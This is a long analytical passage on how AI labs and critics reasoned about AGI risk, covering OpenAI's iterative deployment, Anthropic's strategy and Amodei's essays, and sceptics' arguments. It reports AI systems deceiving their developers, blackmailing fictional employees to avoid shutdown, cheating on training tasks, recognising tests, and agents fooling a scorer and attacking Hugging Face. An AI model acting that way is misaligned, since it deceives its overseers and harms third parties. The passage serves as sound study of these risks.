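Soares later published his notes on the draft beside the final wording, in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. These are some of the main exchanges:

| Altman's draft | Soares's comment | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing weaker systems will "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right | It doesn't help with the one-chance problems he expects | It will "minimize" such situations |
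| OpenAI will change its plans if the dangers of release outweigh the benefits | Too vague | Specifies plans "around continuous deployment" |
| Safety and capabilities often have to advance together | Capabilities are so far ahead that a pause would leave years of safety work to do | Adds that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress |
| People should share access to AGI widely and fairly | In the short term, this is like "a nuclear bomb in every household" | No change |

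Other people commented on the draft too, so Soares may not have prompted every change. His impression was that Altman had reworded sentences to make room for other views without changing his mind on the important disagreements.

The change from "avoid" to "minimize" matters most. Soares expected a sharp jump in ability at some point, even if OpenAI released its earlier systems gradually. If he was right, people could learn a lot from chatbots and still have only one chance with the first system able to overpower them. The final wording allows for this possibility, but Altman did not say what OpenAI would do about it.

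Soares also suspected that iterative deployment was a rationalization for carrying on with the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. He pointed out that researchers can learn from existing systems by studying how they work inside, without building stronger ones. Altman argued in the essay that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Both can be true. The two men disagreed about how much researchers had left to learn from the models of 2023, and Soares thought there was enough for many years.

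### More chips

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that this would increase the overhang Altman had warned about a year earlier. Lovely did not expect him to raise the full sum, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment.

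The objection is strong, because building more chips both shortens the timeline and speeds up the takeoff. Suppose AGI arrives when the world has a million chips, because training it takes that many. If the stock doubles every two years, it reaches ten million 6.6 years later. If new factories make the stock double every year, AGI arrives sooner, still with a million chips in the world, but the stock reaches ten million only 3.3 years later. Altman's argument works for a developer who reaches AGI early by finding better methods for the chips that already exist.

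One possible reply is that an overhang consists of unused hardware. If every new chip immediately starts running the latest models, AI improves a little with each delivery and developers can correct mistakes as they go. This makes a sudden jump less likely, but it doesn't remove the danger, because chips that serve customers could quickly be switched to running AI systems that do AI research.

The $7 trillion plan was only a report, but the spending since has been real. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* reports that OpenAI says it will spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure through 2030, less than half of what it first promised. Altman told Collison that the build-out would clearly be the most expensive infrastructure project in history, and that he didn't have a good answer for how much computing power would be enough. He also expected to get far more out of each chip than he once had. In the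 example above, software that cuts the chips needed per copy to a tenth has the same effect on the first day as having ten times as many chips.

### Did release intensify the race?

Scott Alexander began *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his response to Altman's essay, by imagining a fine statement from ExxonMobil that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI said it was already becoming more cautious. But Altman's essay gave no test for when the balance of risks would have shifted, so OpenAI would decide that itself while it had a product to sell.

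On the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, a commenter on *Planning for AGI and beyond* used Altman's own argument to criticize OpenAI. The commenter was willing to believe that short timelines could make coordination easier, but only if developers worked hard at coordinating. ChatGPT, the commenter argued, seemed to have shortened timelines and made coordination worse, so OpenAI got the downside without the benefit. A commenter on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* reported that a Peking University professor had just told a political conference that China must go all in to beat the United States to AGI. Neither comment proves that ChatGPT caused the race, but both are consistent with Hassabis's view of chatbots.

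Altman defended OpenAI's pace on a podcast in July 2025, saying that if the company didn't move quickly, someone else would, and AI might end up with people who cared less about its effects on society, Fortune (2025) reports. This may well be true of any one company, but every team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model could say the same while cutting its safety level. The argument also doesn't depend on takeoff speed, since a developer could make it whether it expected a takeoff of ten years or ten days.

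### Altman's change of view

The 2023 argument was easier to accept for people who already expected a slow takeoff. Altman was one of them, and told the New York Times that year that he expected a "very slow takeoff". Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed. Asked online about Altman's remark, he answered that "a lot of people in OpenAI are mistaken" and that he hoped they would change their minds. He suggested that they try every setting in an interactive forecasting model of takeoff and, if no reasonable combination gave a curve like the one they expected, build a different model that did. He had not yet discussed the question with the company's leaders. He left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded the AI Futures Project.

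Altman has since moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In a January 2025 interview, he said a fast takeoff was more possible than he had thought a couple of years earlier. By "fast" he meant a few years instead of a decade, which Christiano would have called slow. The same month, he predicted on Adam Grant's podcast that AI agents would do work that would normally take a whole organization many years, according to Dyos (2025), *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter*. But his essay *Reflections*, also from that month, restated OpenAI's commitment to iterative release, according to Metacast's summary, *"Reflections" by Sam Altman*.

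Meanwhile, OpenAI was becoming more confident that progress would be continuous. In a 2025 blog post, the company wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single breakthrough, and that it would learn about safety from systems already in use (The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). This is compatible with Altman's new view, since a takeoff can be both continuous and fast.

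Altman combined the two in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He opened by saying that the takeoff had started, but he described a smooth curve on which people quickly get used to each new wonder. He also wrote that if AI let researchers do ten years' work in a year, or in a month, progress would obviously be very different. "Gentle" therefore describes how the change would feel to people living through it, and we can infer little from it about how long the change would last.

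Altman sounded less relaxed afterwards. In December 2025 he told a television audience that he was worried about the rate of change, and said of giving people time to adapt that "you could imagine us getting that wrong" (Fortune (2025)). At a public interview in New Delhi in February 2026, he said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and added that this was stressful (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026)). He also said that OpenAI's internal tools were speeding up its own research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. In late April, Collison joked that the singularity had begun on 1 January, and Altman replied that "it does feel like we are somehow in the takeoff."

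A faster takeoff weakens the case for iterative deployment even if progress is smooth. Suppose a company releases ten models during the takeoff and needs six months to find and fix the main faults in each. If the takeoff lasts five years, the company can apply what it learned from each model to the next. If it lasts one year, the models come out about five weeks apart, and the company will release about five more before it has finished fixing the first.

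### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever tried the opposite approach. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Having no products also meant that rivals would have no launches to respond to. But the staff would have to work for years in the conditions that had unsettled OpenAI's staff for eight months, with little outside evidence to check their beliefs against.

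In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, because people find it very hard to imagine a powerful AI they haven't seen. He still saw advantages in staying out of the market, but thought that even a company that went straight to superintelligence would have to release it gradually.

This supports only part of Altman's case. Showing people a powerful system helps them understand it and decide what rules they want. But a company that releases superintelligence in stages has already built it, and building it was the step that worried Soares most.

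### What the argument rests on now

The hardware argument is much weaker now, because early AGI was supposed to arrive before a large stock of chips had been built, and OpenAI is helping to build that stock. Altman and his colleagues suggested in 2023 that the leading developers agree to limit the yearly growth of AI ability, but the developers have made no such agreement. The remaining arguments for early release are that rivals would release similar systems anyway and that society learns from each release in time for the next.

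Altman thinks learning from early release has worked. "It has all gone quite well so far," he said in September 2026 in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, though he added that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable. About two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. That attack came out of the company's own testing, so customers could not have found the fault first. Releasing a chatbot to millions of people reveals much less about what a group of agents will do inside a developer's network than about how the chatbot treats its users.

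Altman's 2023 essay also said that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, partly to give society time to adapt. This was a secondary point when he expected a very slow takeoff. If takeoff is as fast as he now thinks, the argument for early release depends on such a slowdown, because otherwise there won't be enough time between models to learn from each one.

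## What did Anthropic's founders keep, and what did they reject?

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six colleagues in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had debated AI risk with Holden Karnofsky in 2011, led the company's first investment round, worth $124 million. Karnofsky, who is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, joined the staff in 2025. Amodei had also taken part in the 2011 debate, as a sceptic. He later shared much of the worry about AI risk, but he still distrusts the abstract arguments for it.

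### Turning the worries into experiments

In 2016 Amodei and Chris Olah, another future founder of Anthropic, were working at Google. With four co-authors, including Paul Christiano, they tried to restate the danger as a set of faults that researchers could study in ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, cited Bostrom's book as an example of the "extreme scenarios" that nobody needed to invoke in order to discuss accidents. They thought such scenarios could lead to speculation that lacked precision. Their own example was a robot that cleans an office:

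- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking.** Its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to check all its work, so it has to learn from occasional checks that sweet wrappers are rubbish and stray phones are not.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
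- **Distributional shift.** It takes habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

The robot that shuts its eyes has the same fault as Omohundro's chess program, which raises the number in its register instead of winning games. Unlike Omohundro's paper, the 2016 paper proposed experiments, such as putting a simulated agent in a room full of vases to see whether it learned to avoid breaking them without being told to.

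Even the small version of the problem was hard. One idea was to penalize an agent for having too much influence over its surroundings. A standard measure of this influence counts, in bits, how precisely the agent can control its surroundings. But a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses has only two settings, so by that measure it gives the agent at most one bit of influence.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested tripwires, deliberate weaknesses that only a badly behaved agent would exploit. They admitted that a capable agent might recognize a tripwire and misbehave less obviously, which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Otherwise they left out most of the early writers' broader argument, including the intelligence explosion and the race to build AI first.

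Their choice of problems has held up well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had spent days trying to fool an automated scorer, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had warned in 2016 that an agent that finds an easy way to cheat won't be inclined to stop. But the paper is mostly about single agents and barely covers hundreds of agents helping one another.

### The scaling laws

The founders' view of how AI progresses came from a different line of research. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Four of the ten authors, including Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, and found that it fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power,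 *C*:

**loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05)**

Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much. A small fall in loss can still mean a large gain in ability. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by Anthropic, attributes the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mostly to using about 250 times as much computing, which by the formula would cut the loss by only about 24%.

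Anthropic guessed in 2023 that the computing used for the largest models would grow another thousandfold in five years. That would cut the models' loss by a further 29%, and many people at the company felt it could bring human-level performance on most tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that this judgment relied on intuition, since no formula converts loss into ability. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10%.

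The curve is good evidence for Christiano's view that progress is continuous, at least in what the curve measures, but it is not evidence for a slow takeoff. The 2023 document also noted that large models sometimes change in sudden, unpredictable ways, and that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift".

### Building in order to study

*Core views* declined to bet on how hard alignment would turn out to be. It planned for three cases:

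| How hard is alignment? | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|
| **Easy:** existing methods are nearly enough | Speed up useful applications and work on misuse and social disruption |
| **Middling:** catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Find the risks and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| **Very hard:** nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect the evidence, sound the alarm and try to stop development |

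Anthropic warned that the very hard case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist, because a model might only pretend to be safe when tested. This concern was a main reason for its work on interpretability, which tries to determine what a network is computing by examining its internals.

The company also argued that safety researchers need frontier models. Deception and other serious problems might appear only near human level, and some safety methods don't work on small models. If large models turned out to be dangerous, only evidence from large models would persuade anyone. Researchers also have to be able to train a model and examine its internals, so renting access to another company's model would not be enough.

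The obvious objection is that a safety-minded company that trains frontier models adds a competitor to the race. The founders had arguably sped up the race once already. By Anthropic's account, they led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because models that could read and write would be easier to teach about human values. OpenAI later built ChatGPT on that line of models.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on probabilities nobody knows. Suppose the three cases are equally likely, and Anthropic's research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in the middling case and doesn't change it in the easy one. The overall risk then falls by about 1.7 points if the extra competition adds 5 points in the very hard case, but rises by about 1.7 points if it adds 15.

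Anthropic replied in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and that it had held Claude back. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing it only once the gap with public models had narrowed. That was a sacrifice, since ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. But holding back to avoid advancing the frontier is much harder for the company in the lead. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) was describing Anthropic as the company winning the race.

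Amodei (2026) now gives a different reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by getting rivals to copy its good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this would work like a reputation for safety that attracts staff. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His story about recruits is plausible, but rivals can become interested in a practice without making their models safer, and he is judging his own strategy.

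### What intelligence can't hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejected both the idea that such a country would change the world within days and the idea that it would make little difference.

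He borrows from economics the idea that adding more of one input is of limited use when another is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and a laboratory may already have all the intelligence it can use because other things limit its progress. Experiments have to wait for cells to grow, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, clinical trials have legal requirements, and the laws of physics can't be broken.

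Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with six spent on thinking and four on trials that nobody can speed up. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave four years, so the project would go only two and a half times as fast. But many projects can run at once, so the number of discoveries per year could rise much more. Amodei thought the rate of major discoveries in biology could increase tenfold or more. As evidence that talent was the limiting factor, he noted that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realized they could use it to edit genes.

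This is a strong answer to Yudkowsky's story of an AI that orders proteins by email and soon has molecular factories, but a much weaker one to the software version of the argument, because software research needs computers, not cell cultures. In a footnote, Amodei said he expected self-improvement to happen but to matter less than people might imagine, since factors other than intelligence would eventually limit its effects. That may be true of its effects on medicine, but control depends on how capable the systems become, and they could far exceed human ability while the first drug trials were still running.

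### Which parts of the classic argument survive?

In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepted that an AI "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and asked why it might.

The classic argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a model that learns thousands of different tasks might learn to seek power in general. Amodei thinks this could happen but rejects the claim that it must, calling it "a vague conceptual argument" that people have mistaken for proof. He objects most to the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that a model picks up many humanlike characters from the text it learns from, and that later training mostly selects among them.

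On this view the danger is that a model ends up with a bad or unstable character. It might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals. Amodei argues only that models show many strange behaviours, that some of these will be persistent and destructive, and that the results will get worse as models become more capable. He doesn't claim that either example is likely.

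His evidence comes largely from Anthropic's own experiments. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined the company's employees. When they told Claude they would shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and other companies' models often did the same. In a third experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began behaving badly in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the tasks. It could then cheat without thinking of itself as bad.

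Critics say such experiments entrap the model. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps nobody has noticed. The third experiment best supports his answer, since it used real training tasks. It also supports his distrust of theory, because I doubt anyone would have worked out that remedy from Omohundro's drives.

However, a defender of the classic argument could say that its conclusion about single-mindedness applies to systems far stronger than present models, so present models can't refute it. Amodei himself notes that models become more coherent as they take on longer tasks. His version is also harder to test than the one he rejects, because his predicts no particular kind of misbehaviour and almost any kind would seem to confirm it.

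Amodei kept more of the treacherous turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. A test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it. Amodei also thinks hidden faults are especially likely to appear as systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have many more ways to act and to hide what they do. That brings back part of Soares's worry about having only one chance.

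### From "untenable" to necessary

In the January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for building it was too simple to suppress, and that if democratic countries held back, authoritarian ones would keep going. He hoped for a slight slowdown at most. Democracies could deny their rivals advanced chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

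Amodei was already less relaxed about self-improvement than in 2024. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought that in as little as one or two years, one generation of models might be able to build the next without people. A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

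Others in the industry called for slower progress before Amodei did. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Amodei (2026) then wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that developers "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable.

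He gave two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

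His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

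Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Soares, who thought in 2023 that researchers already had years of work to do on existing models, would presumably reject the comparison with bacteria. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) may also conflict with it, since that paper treated much simpler systems as worth experimenting on.

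Neither of Amodei's reasons answers his own objection from January that rivals would keep going. Suppose democratic countries are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed while their rivals continue at full speed. The rivals catch up after 24 months, during which the leaders make progress that would have taken them 12 months at full speed. The leaders have gained 12 extra months, the length of their lead, and they would gain the same 12 months at any other reduced speed. Without the third step, they would therefore need a lead of a year or two to gain an extra year or two.

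Karpf also objects that the person proposing to slow the race runs the company that is ahead in it. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei partly meets this objection by including outside evaluators in his plan and asking for government involvement. A company can also benefit from a rule that is good for everyone. But an agreement that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, so others have good reason to want someone else to set the speed.

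In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Sam Altman had suggested something similar in a 2015 post, which Amodei read in draft. Altman wanted regulators to require human approval for each round of self-improvement. Amodei still opposes a complete stop, though Anthropic has delayed training its next model. He writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

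### How much did the founders change their minds?

Amodei's view of what makes AI dangerous has changed less than the essays might suggest. In 2016 he preferred to focus on faults that people could demonstrate rather than on arguments about superintelligence, and in 2026 he still does. He has never accepted that power-seeking is inevitable, and the evidence so far doesn't show that it is.

The larger change concerns speed. Recursive self-improvement played no part in the 2016 paper and was only a brief warning in 2023 and a footnote in 2024. In 2026 it became one of his two reasons for slowing down. Good's argument returned because people building AI thought they could see the process starting. Outsiders can only partly check this, because much of the evidence, including Anthropic's figures on automated research, comes from the companies. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence because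 independent investigators examined it, but it shows how agents misbehave rather than how fast they are improving.

The change also exposes a gap in the original case for building frontier models. If the worst problems appear only near human level, a company that builds frontier models to study them needs enough time to do so once it reaches that level. In 2023 Anthropic planned to promise not to develop models beyond certain thresholds unless it could meet safety standards, but such a promise restrains only the company that makes it. As late as January 2026, Amodei thought it was impossible to substantially slow everyone else.

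## Which developers rejected or ignored the arguments?

On 19 November 2014, Mark Zuckerberg had Elon Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto and tried to talk him out of his fear of AI. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's new AI lab, also attended. Musk did not change his mind, according to Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

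Most prominent researchers were closer to Zuckerberg's view than to Musk's. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Nick Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) wrote that people who saw no problem with AI tended to work in the field. Many of them found Bostrom's ideas implausible at a time when AI could barely guide a robot through a door. They made two claims, often together: that dangerous AI was too far off to worry about, and that advanced AI would not be dangerous when it came.

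### Too far off to worry about

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the first claim in 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars (Splinter's *The case against killer robots*). Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he couldn't see how to work on it productively now. He expected a long wait because he thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His evidence was that programs for translating English into Chinese were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

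Ng also wrote, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, that the fear was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when AI was going to put people out of work.

The strongest part of this objection is that early work on an unknown technology may be wasted, which Shane Legg had also worried about in 2011. But Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their co-authors answered it in 2016 by finding safety problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Ng's timescale has held up less well. He was right that people learn differently, since language models still need far more text than a person does, but machines became very capable without learning as people do.

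Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to show that experts agreed with the sceptics. In March 2016 he had a survey sent to 193 fellows of the main American AI association, asking when "we" would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
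| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had answered "more than 25 years" himself and was very worried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni hadn't asked about danger. Bostrom had asked about it, and more than half of the leading researchers who answered him gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Russell and Dafoe added that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore climate change. They recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as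 "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Etzioni answered that "time will tell". The first ten years passed without superintelligence, as all 80 respondents had predicted. But Croxton (2026), in *I was seriously wrong*, reports that experts now think it may arrive as soon as 2027. That would be 11 years after the survey, in the range that only six respondents chose.

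In 2020 Etzioni made his position easier to test by naming four "canaries", achievements that would warn us that human-level AI was getting closer. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints his article with a critic's comments. The canaries have fared like this:

- **AI that frames its own learning problems.** People still set the overall aims. But by September 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction, under supervision (Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026)).
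- **Cars that drive as well as people.** Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though they can't yet go everywhere a human driver can.
- **AI doctors.** Chatbots can question a patient and suggest a diagnosis, which is a large part of the job but not all of it.
- **A substantive conversation.** In 2020 Amazon's Alexa couldn't advise Etzioni about a trophy that was too large for his carry-on bag. ChatGPT could hold a conversation on almost any subject by the end of 2022.

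After the first "canary", an achievement signaling that human-level AI was approaching, Etzioni expected "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic pointed out that if these achievements do show that human-level AI is close, waiting for them leaves little time to prepare. Less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down because safety work was not keeping up.

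LeCun misjudged the pace too. Metz reports that two weeks before DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo in January 2016, LeCun said such a machine was unlikely to exist. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that the debate about extinction was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. According to Business Insider, he also said that the models of the time could not plan or really reason. The comparison with cats still has some force, because a kitten learns to get around a house from very little experience. His claim about reasoning has held up less well, since models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

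Zuckerberg expected a long wait because nobody was close to understanding how intelligence works, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI*. He was right about that, but developers made rapid progress without that understanding. In 2018 he told Congress that many AI systems made decisions in ways that people didn't really understand.

### No wish to dominate

The second claim, which doesn't depend on dates, is that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with autonomy. Etzioni made it in December 2014, comparing the idea of an AI pursuing its own purposes to a calculator making its own calculations (University of Washington's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014)). A commenter on *Etzioni*, a LessWrong discussion of his article, replied that autonomy comes quickly once somebody puts a program in a loop that feeds it the state of the world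 and acts on its output. Developers now sell agents that work roughly this way.

Etzioni's distinction is still useful as advice, because people decide how much autonomy to give a system. In October 2026 he debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who is much more worried than he is. They disagreed about whether the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error, but agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need and that companies can't regulate themselves (Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*).

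Zuckerberg was more dismissive. In January 2016, while announcing that he would build an AI to run his house, he called the danger "far-fetched" and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence (Smith (2016), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Making His Own Personal AI Helper*). The next month he told a German newspaper that machines would serve people by default "unless we really mess something up" (Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*). With that exception he conceded most of what the early writers were arguing, since they thought it would be easy to mess up. When a reporter asked Musk for his reaction, Musk answered that every powerful technology is a double-edged sword, and pointed to a Microsoft chatbot that had quickly turned nasty (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

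LeCun made the fullest case for rejecting the arguments. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article, that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Animals evolved a survival instinct, they wrote, but nobody has to build one into a machine. Even among intelligent animals, the urge to dominate varies. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates.

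Some of this agrees with Bostrom, who also thought that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. The disagreement is about whether a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour. LeCun and Russell argued about this on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would, if it could, press a button to disable a person who might switch it off, however small the chance of being switched off. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would do this without any instinct for survival or power.

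LeCun had several answers:

- The robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Its makers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, such as a penalty for disabling a person.
- They could add new safeguards when they noticed bad behaviour.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

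A penalty would work in Russell's example because we know what to forbid. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such exceptions to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell a system before they have finished. The events of 2026 support Mallah. Anthropic and OpenAI weren't stupid, but Anthropic didn't tell its models which systems were off limits, and OpenAI accidentally rewarded cheating.

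The guardian machine has a similar weakness. Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, pointed out that networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge doesn't work well. OpenAI's agents tried to fool their automated scorer but failed, only because they misunderstood it.

LeCun's best argument was that engineers improve machines step by step. Early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and people fixed both. He also cited Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his own point, since Facebook had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, because the company did correct its mistake, but only after years of use. LeCun's argument therefore depends on a takeoff slow enough to allow such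 corrections.

LeCun also said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Nobody has tested this directly, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can cause at least some serious harm without anyone designing them to. His view of survival instincts has held up better, since several of the agents involved ended their own runs to help the others.

### Meta's change of course

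LeCun led Facebook's lab from 2013 to 2018 and was then the company's chief AI scientist. By 2025 he was arguing that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, while the company, now called Meta, was spending heavily to catch up with rivals that sold such models. That June it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

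In a July 2025 letter titled "Personal Superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and said superintelligence was in sight. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He planned to give everyone a superintelligence of their own, which is close to what OpenAI's founders promised in 2015.

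So Zuckerberg had dropped the claim that it was far off and, in part, the claim that it was safe. But the letter set no limit on self-improvement and didn't explain how anyone would control the result. In September 2026 a Meta vice president signed a public warning about AI. LeCun kept his view and left, announcing in November 2025 that he was starting a company to build systems that learn how the physical world works.

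### Musk and xAI

Musk never thought AI was safe, but he founded another AI company. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the strongest models, and that same month he incorporated xAI.

Musk explained why when he launched the company that July. He said AGI was going to happen, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and a spectator can't do much to influence the outcome. He also didn't want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*). He had funded OpenAI, which he now described as a competitor, for the same reasons. These reasons make sense for someone who mainly fears a monopoly, but another competitor usually increases the risk of losing control of AI, as Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows.

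Musk's approach to safety was to build an AI that was "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He thought such a system would find people too interesting to destroy. However, curiosity is a goal like any other, and more computers and energy would help to satisfy it. Marvin Minsky's imaginary machine is seeking the truth when it uses up the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Curiosity about a living thing also doesn't necessarily protect it, since researchers often kill the mice they study.

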